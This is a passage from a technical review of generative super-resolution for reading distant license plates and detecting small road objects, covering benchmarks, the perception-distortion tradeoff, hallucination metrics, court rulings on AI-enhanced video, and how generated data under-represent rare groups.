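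The pixel term, on the left, favors blurred averages, as a VAE's reconstruction term does, so a smudge that could be a B or an 8 becomes a mixture of the two. The feature term compares the two images using $\phi$, the internal values of an image-recognition network. It penalizes missing edges and textures more than small shifts. The adversarial term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real. SRGAN trains first with the pixel term, then replaces it with the feature term and adds the adversarial term with a weight of 0.001.

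The adversarial loss term penalizes a blurred mixture of B and 8 but gives a sharp B and a sharp 8 equally low penalties, so a sharpened image can show a character that isn't on the real plate.

SRGAN learns to reverse one clean kind of downscaling, but real cameras degrade images in other ways too. Real-ESRGAN (2021) therefore blurs, resizes, adds noise to and compresses each training photograph, with randomly chosen settings, and then repeats the process. Its discriminator also scores every pixel separately instead of giving the whole image one score.

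For plates, researchers have added a text reader to the training. LPSRGAN, as Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, combines random degradations like Real-ESRGAN's with a penalty when a text reader can't read the right characters in the sharpened plate. LCDNet goes further. Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution*, used a text reader as the discriminator and added a loss with three parts:

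$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p(c_k) \;+\; L_P \;+\; \frac{1 - \text{SSIM}}{2}$$

Here $p(c_k)$ is the probability the reader assigns to the correct character at position $k$ of the sharpened plate. The weight $w_k$ grows for characters the reader has often confused, such as B and 8. $L_P$ adds a fixed penalty whenever a letter appears where the plate layout requires a digit, or the reverse. SSIM measures structural similarity to the sharp original and has a maximum of 1.

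The researchers tested LCDNet with and without three parts of its design: a new loss, the plate reader as discriminator, and a change to the network's layers. With none of them, the method made 39.0% of artificially degraded plates readable. Any one of them raised this to about 48%, and all three together to 49.8%. Once the other two were in place, using the reader as discriminator added only 0.4 points, or about 16 of 4,000 test plates. Adversarial training is therefore not essential to LCDNet, as long as the generator gets other feedback on which characters are correct.

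### Results on real distant plates

To test these methods on real images, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues recorded vehicles on a road at the Federal University of Paraná in Curitiba, Brazil. Their dataset, UFPR-SR-Plates, contains 10,000 vehicle passages, each with five frames taken when the vehicle was far from the camera and five when it was close. The researchers took the labels from the close frames and checked them by hand. In half of the videos, the typical distant plate is 35 pixels wide, or at most 5 pixels per character.

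The researchers sharpened the distant plates with five methods and gave the results to a plate reader called GP_LPR. PLNET is an older plate-specific network from the same group, and SR3 is a diffusion model. These are the results for 4,005 test passages:

| Images given to the reader | All 7 characters correct | At least 5 correct | All correct, votes over five frames | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
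| Distant frames, not sharpened | 2.2% | 20.1% | not tested | |
| SR3 | 18.4% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 12.3 s |
| LPSRGAN | 19.6% | 67.4% | 28.8% | 5 ms |
| Real-ESRGAN | 20.2% | 71.8% | 29.5% | 35 ms |
| PLNET | 29.9% | 76.9% | 40.9% | 25 ms |
| LCDNet | 29.9% | 77.1% | 42.3% | 62 ms |
| Close frames, not sharpened | 85.2% | 99.8% | not tested | |

The voting picks the most common character at each position. Suppose three frames of the plate ABC1234 are read as 8BC1234, ABC1Z34 and ABC1239. Each reading is wrong, but voting gives the right plate. For LCDNet, voting over five frames added 12.4 points, more than the gap between the best and worst methods on a single frame.

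The camera mattered even more. With LCDNet and five votes, the plate reader got 61.4% of plates right in videos recorded at 1920 by 1080 pixels, but only 23.5% at 1280 by 960. Even Real-ESRGAN reached 41.6% on the sharper videos. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets contain different vehicle passages, but a road operator would probably gain more from a better camera than from a better super-resolution network.

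The baseline of 2.2% may make super-resolution look more effective than it is. Nascimento and colleagues don't state which images GP_LPR was trained on. If it was trained mainly on sharp plates, it failed on the distant ones partly because they differed from its training images, and training it on blurred plates might have closed much of the gap. The choice of reader may also favor LCDNet. In 2024, the group used GP_LPR to guide LCDNet's training and tested it with a different reader to avoid bias, but the 2025 benchmark uses GP_LPR for testing. The effect can't be very large, though, because PLNET does as well as LCDNet on single frames.

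### Why artificially shrunk plates mislead

LPSRGAN scored 93.9% on synthetic test data in its original paper and 19.6% on UFPR-SR-Plates. The switch to real images explains only part of this drop. The tests used different collections of plates, and Nascimento, Lima and colleagues rebuilt LPSRGAN for the second test because its developers had published no code. They also replaced the text reader that guides its training.

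The 2024 LCDNet paper allows a cleaner comparison, because its researchers tested three methods on plates they had degraded themselves, with repeated noise and resizing, and then on pairs of real distant and close plates:

| Method | Artificially degraded plates read | Real distant plates read |
|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| PLNET | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| SR3 | 43.1% | 31.7% |
| LCDNet | 49.8% | 39.5% |

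The real plates were easier to read than the artificial ones before sharpening, yet every method did worse on them afterward. SR3 beat PLNET on the artificial plates but lost to it on the real ones. The real test contained only about 370 plates, but UFPR-SR-Plates confirms the result on a much larger set, where PLNET leads SR3 by 11.5 points. A buyer who relied on the artificial test would have picked SR3 over PLNET, even though SR3 does worse on real plates and is several hundred times slower.

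Artificial shrinking is easier to undo than the loss of detail in a distant plate, partly because the program applies a known procedure that a network can learn to reverse. Shrinking also reduces random noise, to about a quarter of its original strength if each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones. A plate that is small because the car is far away has full-strength noise in every pixel, and motion blur and video compression then remove more detail. In real pairs, the car has also moved between the distant and the close frame, so the images don't match pixel by pixel as artificial pairs do, and the pixel term gives the generator a less accurate target.

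### Reading the blurred frames directly

Sharpening a frame adds no information about the particular plate in it. The generator fills in detail based on how plates generally look, and a plate-recognition model can learn those patterns from the same training images. The sharpening step may therefore be unnecessary.

The best evidence so far comes from a competition at the 2026 International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR), described in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026). Participants received training images from 20,000 vehicle passages, with five distant and five close frames of each. The test used only five distant frames of each of 3,000 other vehicles. A plate counted as correct only if all seven characters were right, and each team could submit at most three times in the final phase. Of 269 registered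 teams, 99 submitted valid entries. The average score was 61.3%.

| Place | Plates read correctly | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.13% | Trains a super-resolution network and a reader together |
| 2 | 81.73% | Aligns the five frames and combines them inside the reader |
| 3 | 80.17% | Reads each frame directly with four readers, then votes |

The third-place team, from Fudan University and a Shanghai laboratory, chose not to use super-resolution and treated the task as ordinary text recognition on poor images. Its four readers produced 20 readings per vehicle, and the team combined them by voting on each character. The description of the second-place system includes no super-resolution stage either, and that system finished only 12 plates behind the winner.

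Super-resolution may still be useful. The winning team used it, and the close frames may have helped as a training target because they gave the plate-reading network sharp versions of the blurred strokes. But the top three systems differ in many other ways, including their plate-reading models, training data and methods of combining frames, and the winner used three extra public datasets. The 2-point difference between first and third place therefore can't be attributed to super-resolution.

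Reading the frames directly has an advantage in principle, because the reader can combine the probabilities from all the frames before choosing a character. Suppose a character is an R, and the reader assigns B a probability of 55%, 55% and 5% in three frames, with the rest on R. If the frames are independent, multiplying gives 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.015 for B and 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.192 for R, so the reader correctly chooses R. If a generator first turns the first two frames into a crisp B and the third into a crisp R, the reader assigns a high probability to the letter in each image and wrongly chooses B by two votes to one. The winning team reduced this problem by training the generator and reader together and adding up the reader's raw scores over all five frames before choosing any characters.

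The competition's 82.13% and the 42.3% for LCDNet with votes come from different test images and training data, so they don't show that the competition's systems are twice as good. The competition's test images come from new recordings, with the camera pointing in another direction. They include rain and night, which should make them harder, but all the new videos have the higher resolution, at which LCDNet reached 61.4%. Four fifths of the test plates have the newer Mercosur layout, compared with half in UFPR-SR-Plates. The winner also trained on 19,000 passages, compared with 3,965 in the earlier benchmark. To isolate the effect of super-resolution, someone would have to train the same reader on the distant frames with and without sharpening, and count votes the same way for both.

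Delay matters little when police search recordings for a vehicle. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes an entry to another plate-reading contest. The system sharpens six images per vehicle, reads them with two models and leaves out low-confidence characters. It takes 1.7 seconds per vehicle, well within the contest's 60-second limit, but a moving car has much less time.

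### Sharpening before detection

Detectors have the same difficulty with distant pedestrians as plate readers have with distant plates. Perceptual GAN, published in 2017, was an early attempt to solve this with adversarial training. Its generator alters the detector's internal features for a small object until they resemble those of a large one. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the altered features from real ones, and a second branch checks whether the altered features lead to the right class and bounding box. Because the method doesn't produce a sharper image, it doesn't have to reconstruct details that matter only to human viewers. It was tested on traffic signs and pedestrians.

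Most later systems sharpen the image itself and pass it to an ordinary detector. Tests on shrunk photographs show that this can improve or worsen detection scores. Haqiqi, Arifin and Satyawan (2025), in *Enhancing Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles in Low-Resolution Environments*, doubled the resolution of road images with a non-GAN network. The mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 77.8 to 88.2, but the average over thresholds up to 0.95 fell from 61.1 to 59.9. The detector apparently found more vehicles but drew its boxes less precisely. The researchers nevertheless describe both scores as improved.

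*Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection* (Luncanu and Spînu, 2026) compares super-resolution with plain enlargement by a fixed formula, a control that many studies lack. On shrunk COCO photographs, plain enlargement gave an mAP of 37.7. Three versions of a simple super-resolution network gave 35.9, 35.6 and 34.2, although all three produced images closer to the originals. The version with the best structural similarity had the lowest mAP. The researchers did beat plain enlargement on the F-score for small objects by training the network with detection in mind and applying only 15% of its correction to the enlarged image.

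Super-resolution gives a small gain at best on real footage when the comparison is reasonably close. In *A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance*, Owor, Asamoah and colleagues (2025) combined several detectors on images from 35 wide-angle traffic cameras in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Adding a detector that ran on images enlarged to four times their size by super-resolution raised the F-score from 61.4 to 62.3. Adding another that processed the image in overlapping slices, a method that generates no new detail, raised it to 63.7. Part of each gain may come from having one more detector.

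On a car, the detector also has to be fast. Naj, Vaishnav and Bhattacharya, in *How Far is too Far?*, timed three super-resolution networks on whole frames of 640 by 360 pixels, using a consumer graphics card. At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 meters per second, so the delays translate into distance:

| Network | Delay per frame | Distance traveled at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| CARN, a lightweight network | 0.12 s | 3 m |
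| ESRGAN, the successor of SRGAN | 0.99 s | 28 m |
| SwinIR, a larger network | 2.50 s | 69 m |

Detecting an obstacle at 80 meters instead of 40 gives the car an extra 1.4 seconds. ESRGAN would take about two thirds of that time, and SwinIR would take more than all of it.

Naj and colleagues therefore sharpen only the distant parts of the image. Two side-by-side cameras measure depth, and a program cuts out regions more than 40 meters away. CARN enlarges these regions in about 40 milliseconds for a large detector, while a small detector handles the rest of the frame. On 100 real frames from KITTI, the system found an average of 11.8 objects per frame, compared with 8.6 for slicing and 6.3 for a detector alone. The researchers report gains of 27% at 50 to 100 meters and 35% beyond 100 meters.

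The total delay is unclear. The text gives 80 milliseconds per frame, but the stages in the timing chart add up to 189, which would make the system slower than slicing, which takes 136. Even in 189 milliseconds, a vehicle travels only about 5 meters, so the extra range would be worth the delay if the detections are reliable. But the researchers don't report false alarms, which matter because braking for objects that aren't there is also dangerous.

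It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from super-resolution. KITTI's original frames are about 1,240 pixels wide, and the researchers reduced that width by nearly half before using a network to restore the detail. The car could instead have cropped the distant regions from the original frames. The researchers also didn't run the large detector on the same regions after plain enlargement, which takes almost no time and beat all three standard networks in Luncanu and Spînu's test.

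## When does a sharpened image show what was never there?

A sharpened image can show something that was never there whenever the blurred original matches more than one sharp picture. The generator produces only one of them, and a realistic generator makes it look as clear as if the camera had recorded it. A distant license plate can usually be read several ways, so a sharpened version can be a useful lead but is poor proof of the plate number.

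Comparing a sharpened image with the camera's frame doesn't always reveal an error. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), a study of brain scans, distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which are consistent with it. If a sharpened license plate contains an intrinsic hallucination, shrinking it again gives a different image from the camera's. A plate with an extrinsic hallucination shrinks to the same blurred image as the real plate, so detecting the error takes a sharp photograph of that plate or other knowledge about the vehicle.

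### One smudged character

Suppose one character on a distant plate is a smudge. Given the smudge and how plates generally look, it is an 8 with probability 0.5, a B with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that the squared pixel error between any two of these characters is 100.

A generator trained only to minimize squared error outputs the average of the three characters, weighted by their probabilities. The strokes on the left are paler than those on the right because a 3 lacks them. Nobody can read the result with certainty, but the image shows that the character is uncertain. A generator could instead draw the most likely character every time, which here is an 8.

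Suppose a smudged character on a number plate has a 50% chance of being an 8, a 30% chance of being a B and a 20% chance of being a 3. A perfectly realistic generator has to produce each character as often as it really occurs behind such smudges, so it has to pick one at random with these probabilities. The pick matches the real plate with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The sharpened character is therefore wrong 62% of the time, even though it always looks clear.

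| Output | Average squared error | Shows a wrong character | An ideal observer can tell it from real characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 31 | Shows no definite character | 100% of the time |
| Always an 8 | 50 | 50% | 75% of the time |
| Random pick | 62 | 62% | 50% of the time |

The observer in the last column gets equal numbers of real and generated characters and knows how often each character should occur. Against the generator that always draws an 8, the observer calls every 8 "generated" and everything else "real". This labels all the generated characters and half of the real ones correctly, or 75% overall. Against the random pick, the observer can only guess.

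Most super-resolution GANs lie between the last two rows. SRGAN, for example, takes no random numbers as input, so it would draw the same character each time it received exactly the same blurred image. But two frames of the same plate never contain identical noise, and a small difference can change the output from an 8 to a B.

### Why realism costs accuracy

The table is a small case of a general result. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that a method for restoring images cannot be as accurate as possible and fully realistic at once, except in special cases. They call the average error distortion. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images, which they relate to the success rate of the ideal observer:

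$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac12\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X}) + \tfrac12$$

Here $p_X$ is how often each image occurs among real images, and $p_{\hat X}$ is how often it occurs among outputs. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies. For the generator that always draws an 8, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, which gives the 75% in the table.

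Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic the outputs can be if the average error may not exceed $D$:

$$P(D) = \min\big\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \,:\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D \,\big\}$$

Here $X$ is the original image and $\hat X$ the output, $\Delta$ is any measure of error, and $d$ is any measure of the difference between their distributions. The minimum covers all methods that receive only the blurred image. A lower $P$ means more realistic images. The researchers prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, so the best achievable realism improves only if the method may make larger errors. For most choices of $d$, the curve is also convex, so the tradeoff is most severe at its ends. For example, when a method is already almost perfectly realistic, a little more realism requires much larger errors. Changing the measure of error can make the tradeoff milder but doesn't remove it.

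For squared error, they also give a limit on the cost. If $D_{\min}$ is the smallest possible error and $D_{\max}$ is the smallest error of any perfectly realistic method, then

$$D_{\max} \le 2 D_{\min}$$

Picking at random according to the probabilities always gives exactly twice the minimum error, as in the table, where 62 is twice 31. The example reaches this limit because all its outputs come from one smudge. Over a collection of different images, a better method can sometimes be perfectly realistic with less error.

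Developers can choose a GAN's position on this curve directly by adjusting the weight of the adversarial term in its loss. A higher weight makes the images more realistic and less accurate. Blau and Michaeli trained a GAN to clean noisy images of handwritten digits, and as they raised the weight, its outputs changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. They also compared 16 super-resolution methods on ordinary photographs, and none combined the lowest error with the highest realism. The most realistic methods had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.4 times that of the most accurate ones, or about twice the squared error.

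Always choosing the most likely image causes a different problem. Some of the digit images were blank, and as the noise increased, this rule produced more blanks. Blank images are all identical while handwritten digits vary, so a blank was often the most probable single image even when a digit was there. In a road scene, the same rule would tend to replace a faint pedestrian with empty road.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, connect realism with hallucination more directly. They measure how unpredictable the errors are, using a quantity from information theory called entropy power. Some uncertainty is inherent in the task, because the blurred image $Y$ does not determine the original $X$:

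$$U_{\text{inherent}} = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{\frac{2}{d} h(X|Y)}$$

In this formula, $h(X|Y)$ is the entropy of the original given the blurred image, and $d$ is the number of values in the image. The researchers prove that a perfectly realistic method has at least twice this uncertainty. Roughly, the true image could vary by the inherent amount, and a realistic output must vary by as much again, independently of the true image. The theorem is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because it requires outputs to be realistic for each blurred input, not just over the whole collection.

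Entropy could not be computed for full-size images, so the experiments use an upper bound based on how the errors vary together. On that measure, too, no super-resolution method was both highly realistic and low in uncertainty. But the theorem gives the minimum uncertainty for the best possible method. It doesn't give the error rate of any particular product or distinguish a changed leaf from a changed license plate.

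Both results depend on what the camera recorded. If the input completely determines the original, there is no inherent uncertainty, and the conflict between sharpness and accuracy disappears. Better cameras and additional frames can therefore make an image both sharper and more accurate, but a better generator working from the same blurred input eventually reaches a limit.

### How researchers measure hallucination

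The usual super-resolution scores measure pixel error or visual appeal, so researchers have begun to score hallucination separately. *Hallucination Score* (2025), from the University of Waterloo and Samsung, uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, to rate sharpened images from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). For each rating, the model receives the blurred input, the sharpened image and the original. In a test on 276 images with 11 human raters, the model's ratings differed from the human average by about as much as individual raters did.

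The researchers then had the model rate the outputs of four super-resolution models on a test set of about 3,000 images. Across all four, sharper images tended to contain slightly more hallucination, with a correlation of −0.22 between sharpness and the score. A buyer who picks the sharpest output could therefore get one with more hallucinated detail.

*Hallucination Score* mainly penalizes details that people would recognize as wrong or out of place, such as distorted text or feathers on a stone. This makes sense for a phone camera, whose users don't mind if the grass in the photo differs from the real grass. It is less suitable for license plates, because a crisp B looks normal even if the plate has an 8.

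Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, count any loss or change of content, as well as any unsupported addition. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, first writes questions and short answers about the original image. It then estimates how well each answer fits the original and the sharpened image. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the score is

$$s(I;q,a) = \ell(I;q,a) - \ell(\varnothing;q,a)$$

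where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Subtracting the value without an image, $\ell(\varnothing;q,a)$, removes answers that the model could have guessed anyway.

Suppose the third character on a plate is an 8 and the generator draws a B. The answer "8" might score 2 on the original and −1 on the sharpened image, which adds 3 to the hallucination total. The model also writes questions about the sharpened image and checks them against the original to catch details the generator added. If "B" scores 2 on the sharpened image and −1 on the original, the difference is again 3, but a safety margin of 0.5 reduces the contribution to 2.5. The program averages the contributions in each direction and adds the two averages. A second version, VHA+, is a small network trained to predict the result from the two images.

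Ryou and colleagues tested this on 540 images from six generators, with about 20 human ratings for each. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SSIM (structural similarity) | 0.01 |
| LPIPS (similarity of learned features) | 0.08 |
| PSNR (based on pixel error) | 0.16 |
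| CLIP (similarity of image content) | 0.28 |
| Instructions from *Hallucination Score*, with another model | 0.54 |
| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+ | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.66 is good enough to compare generators over many images, but the score for a single image can still be far off. The comparison with *Hallucination Score* is not quite fair, because Ryou and colleagues ran its instructions on the smaller model that VHA uses, not on GPT-4o.

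Conventional scores did much better in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution* (Rocafort, Su and colleagues, 2025). At least 12 people compared each of 723 sharpened images with its original and answered whether the meaning had changed. LPIPS reached a correlation of 0.77 with their answers. The difference from the VHA study probably comes from the images. Rocafort and colleagues included badly damaged inputs and chose results that varied widely in similarity to the original, so a general measure of similarity could separate the worst from the best. In the VHA study, modern generators made the images from moderately reduced inputs, and raters were told to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise. Scores that measure quality without the original failed in both studies.

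Rocafort and colleagues also found that generators fail in different ways. In one of the paper's examples, a man on a quad bike turned into a parakeet. SeeSR, a diffusion model, produced images of high visual quality but often changed their content. The researchers attribute this to a part of SeeSR that describes the blurred image in words, because a wrong description makes the generator draw the wrong thing. StableSR, an older diffusion model whose images look somewhat worse, mostly preserved the content. Two networks with adversarial training, BSRGAN and SwinIR, also did badly, but mainly because their outputs were too vague for people to recognize the objects, which at least alerts viewers to the problem.

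All three groups also retrained existing generators using their findings, and report fewer hallucinations with equal or better image quality. This is compatible with the tradeoff, which limits only methods that are already as good as possible, because current generators apparently still hallucinate more than they have to.

Investigators can't use any of these three scores to check a sharpened frame, because each requires the sharp original. Experts aren't a reliable substitute. When two specialists marked hallucinated areas in 50 brain scans for Kim and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

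Some earlier work on license plates did not measure hallucination. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2019), in *Practical License Plate Recognition in Unconstrained Surveillance Systems with Adversarial Super-Resolution*, conclude from looking at generated examples that their GAN works "without hallucination", but they report no count of wrongly drawn characters. Their system read 93.83% of plates correctly on their own dataset, and the misread plates would have been the natural place to look for such errors. The discriminator also checks how many characters a plate has, which discourages extra or missing characters but not a B in place of an 8. The dataset has 1,800 plate images but only 50 different plates, so the generator could have memorized them if the same plates appeared in training and testing.

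Researchers could fairly easily measure how often sharpening puts false characters on license plates. They know the correct characters in their test sets, so they could have people read the sharpened images and count the characters that are clearly legible but wrong.

### A legible plate can point to the wrong vehicle

An investigator can tell when a plate is too blurred to read, but a sharpened plate with one wrong character shows a complete number that may belong to somebody else. If it does, a search of the vehicle register returns that person's name and address, and police may stop a driver who was never at the scene.

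Even the best systems often misread plates. The winner of the 2026 plate-reading competition described in the previous section misread 17.87% of the vehicles, or 536 of 3,000. Not all of these errors involve a hallucinated image, since several leading teams did not sharpen the frames, but they affect an investigation in the same way.

Ideally, the plate reader would report low confidence when it is wrong. To test this, Laroca and colleagues computed a confidence gap for each team, which is the average confidence in correct readings minus the average confidence in wrong ones:

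| Place | Plates read correctly | Confidence gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.13% | 6.67 |
| 3 | 80.17% | 2.38 |
| 4 | 80.10% | 14.86 |
| 6 | 79.50% | 20.47 |
| 17 | 77.30% | 22.80 |

If the third-place system's confidence averaged 97% when it was right, it would have averaged 94.6% when it was wrong, so a police officer who saw "95%" next to a plate would learn almost nothing about whether the reading was correct. The sixth-place system would be the better choice for many investigations. Its accuracy was only 0.67 percentage points lower, but the gap between its average confidence in correct and incorrect readings was almost nine times as large.

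The gap is only a rough measure. Suppose a reader assigns 99% confidence to every correct reading and 96% to every wrong one. The gap is only 3 points, but a threshold of 97% would separate them perfectly. A small gap is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that the confidence scores are useless. A large gap doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either, since a reader could still assign its wrong answers an average confidence of 60%. To use confidence scores properly, an operator would have to know how often readings at each level are correct. Teams also had little reason to work on this, because the ranking used the gap only to break ties.

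Sharpening the image before reading it makes the problem worse. In the smudge example, a plate reader given a crisp B may assign it 99% confidence, although the probability that the plate has a B is 30%.

### Sharpened video in court

The best-known ruling on sharpened video as evidence came in *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State case. The defendant faced three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed for about ten seconds on a phone. The defense wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. The prosecution objected, and the court excluded the sharpened version in March 2024.

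Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that the defense's expert at the hearing was a filmmaker without forensic training, who did not know what videos the program had learned from or whether it used generative AI. A certified forensic video analyst testifying for the prosecution said that the sharpened video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the program had both added and removed information. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the prosecution's expert also found altered shapes and colors.

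Washington applies the Frye standard, which requires the relevant experts to generally accept a new scientific technique. The court decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not filmmakers, and that they had neither reviewed nor accepted the program. It also found the sharpened video unreliable and likely to confuse the jury, because the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The jury saw the original video and convicted the defendant in May 2024.

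The number of added pixels is the weakest of the objections, because enlarging an image to four times its width and height produces 16 times as many pixels with any method, including the standard formulas that forensic analysts accept. Those formulas compute each new pixel from its neighbors in the frame, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. A trained generator also relies on the images it learned from, which have nothing to do with the case. Resch adds that such programs can give different results on each run, but this depends on the program. A GAN without random inputs will normally repeat its output, including any details it invented.

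*Puloka* is a trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the defense offered little evidence that the program was reliable. A developer with published error rates on similar footage would have a better case. As of December 2025, however, Resch knew of no published American decision that allowed video enhanced by generative AI as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed the ruling. Resch, who writes for defense lawyers, advises them to demand the original file, the software version, all settings and the results of validation tests.

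Forensic guidance is cautious too. Resch reports that the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members come from American law enforcement agencies, warns that machine learning makes it hard to identify and repeat the steps applied to an image. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Relating to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) covers both Frye and the Daubert standard, which federal courts use. Under Daubert, judges consider testing and error rates as well as acceptance by experts, so measurements of hallucination could matter.

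Rules about trial evidence don't prevent police from using a sharpened image earlier in an investigation. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that police and prosecutors may leave the AI step out of their account and present the AI's output as something a person saw. The defense then has no reason to ask for the original frame.

### Partial readings as leads

Supporters of these systems can reply that an investigation doesn't need a perfect reading. Laroca and colleagues argue that better reading of poor images can narrow a search, and that confidence scores can help investigators choose which candidates to check first. The earlier tests support this, because distant plates sharpened with LCDNet yielded at least five correct characters far more often than all seven.

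Such a reading is most useful if the system keeps the alternatives. Suppose a plate has five clear characters and two independent smudges, each an 8, a B or a 3 with the probabilities given earlier. A realistic generator gets both right about 14% of the time (0.38 × 0.38). Choosing the most likely character for each is right 25% of the time. A list of all nine combinations contains the right plate, provided that each smudge really is one of those three characters. If the video shows a white van, searching the register for the nine plates may leave only one or two vehicles to check.

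The plate's layout can shorten the list further. Older Brazilian plates have three letters followed by four digits, so a smudge among the first three characters has to be the B. Among the last four, it has to be an 8 or a 3. Those two had a combined probability of 70%, so the probability of an 8 rises from 50% to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. But in the newer Mercosur layout the fifth character is a letter, so the system has to determine the layout first.

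More frames also help, but less than one might expect, because five frames of the same distant car often share the same angle, blur and compression. When they do, all five can make a B look like an 8, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two cameras.

The reply holds only if investigators treat the plate reading as a lead, which means keeping the original frames, recording every processing step, and confirming the vehicle's make, color and location from other sources before stopping anyone. As a lead, a list of nine possible plates is safer than one sharp picture because the investigator can see how much is still unknown.

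## Which people, places and events do generated data leave out or distort?

Generated data tend to leave out whatever was already scarce in the recordings, such as wheelchair users, children, trailers, foreign road signs and unusual events. Studies of road images show that the datasets are unbalanced and that detectors miss some groups more often than others. But most measurements of how generators worsen such imbalances come from images of faces, clothing and handwritten digits, so applying them to road scenes is an inference.

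### How a rare case disappears

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 street images, or 1%, show a wheelchair user. A generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would also show one in 1% of its images, so the generated data would inherit the shortage. If the generator makes them only half as often, 10,000 generated images contain 50. An equal mixture of real and generated images then has 150 in 20,000, or 0.75%. In general, the share in the mixture is

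$$(1-a)\,p + a\,r\,p$$

where $p$ is the share in the real images, $a$ is the generated part of the mixture, and $r$ is how often the generator makes the rare case relative to its training data.

The detector's training set now contains more pictures of wheelchair users than before, but if training runs for a fixed number of steps, such pictures appear a quarter less often during training.

Repeated training on generated images can lose a rare case even if every generator is accurate on average. Suppose wheelchair users appear in 1% of real images and a generator matches that rate. A sample of 100 generated images will contain no wheelchair users 37% of the time. A new generator trained only on such a sample can't learn to produce them, and neither can any later generator trained on its output. With 1,000 images, the chance of losing them this way is 0.004% per round.

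### What happened with faces

The best-known evidence that GANs amplify a skew in their training data comes from portraits. In *Imagining an Engineer*, Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018) trained DCGAN, an early and widely used GAN, on 13,634 photographs of engineering researchers. Fifteen people judged each of 60 real and 60 generated faces. The share with mostly feminine features fell from 16.67% of the real faces to 5.08% of the generated ones, and the share with non-white skin fell from 30.91% to 13.56%. These samples are small, and the first drop is from about 10 faces to 3.

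*Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up, found the same pattern when it compared 150 faces from each of two GANs with 50 real ones. Non-white faces made up 24% of the real photographs but only 1.33% of DCGAN's output. They made up 11.33% of the output of ProGAN, a newer model, which is roughly the same halving as in the wheelchair example. Feminine faces fell from 20% of the real photographs to 6.67% of DCGAN's output, but ProGAN showed no such drop. A CycleGAN trained in the same study to make celebrities look like engineering professors lightened the skin of non-white people and made women look more masculine. This fits the pressure that adds traffic lights to night scenes, since the discriminator rewards whatever is common among the target images.

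A GAN can also keep the racial proportions of its training data. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained a later model, StyleGAN2-ADA, on sets of faces that were 20%, 50% or 80% Black, with the rest white. The generated faces matched these proportions within the margin of error.

The skew returned when the researchers used truncation, a common trick for getting cleaner images. Truncation moves each latent code $w$ toward the average code $\bar w$:

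$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

Truncation changes nothing at $\psi = 1$ and moves every code halfway to the average at $\psi = 0.5$. On a popular collection of portraits, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0% at $\psi = 0.5$. In the set that was 80% Black, truncation favored Black faces, so it amplifies whichever group is in the majority. Human raters thought the truncated images looked better, so an engineer who picks settings by eye may remove the rare cases without noticing. The filter that Laroca and colleagues applied to generated license plates similarly discarded some unusual but correct plates.

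Comparable counts for road scenes seem to be missing, although several groups report the problem. *Data augmentation with Symbolic-to-Real Image Translation GANs for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2019) mentions that an ordinary GAN failed to produce varied signs. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* notes that generators often struggle to depict extreme weather and accidents faithfully or to produce them frequently. In nuScenes, bicycles appear only about 2.3% as often as cars, and *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) blames such imbalances for poorly drawn objects in rare classes. To counter this, it uses a loss that gives more weight to the pixels of rare objects.

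### Asking for the rare class

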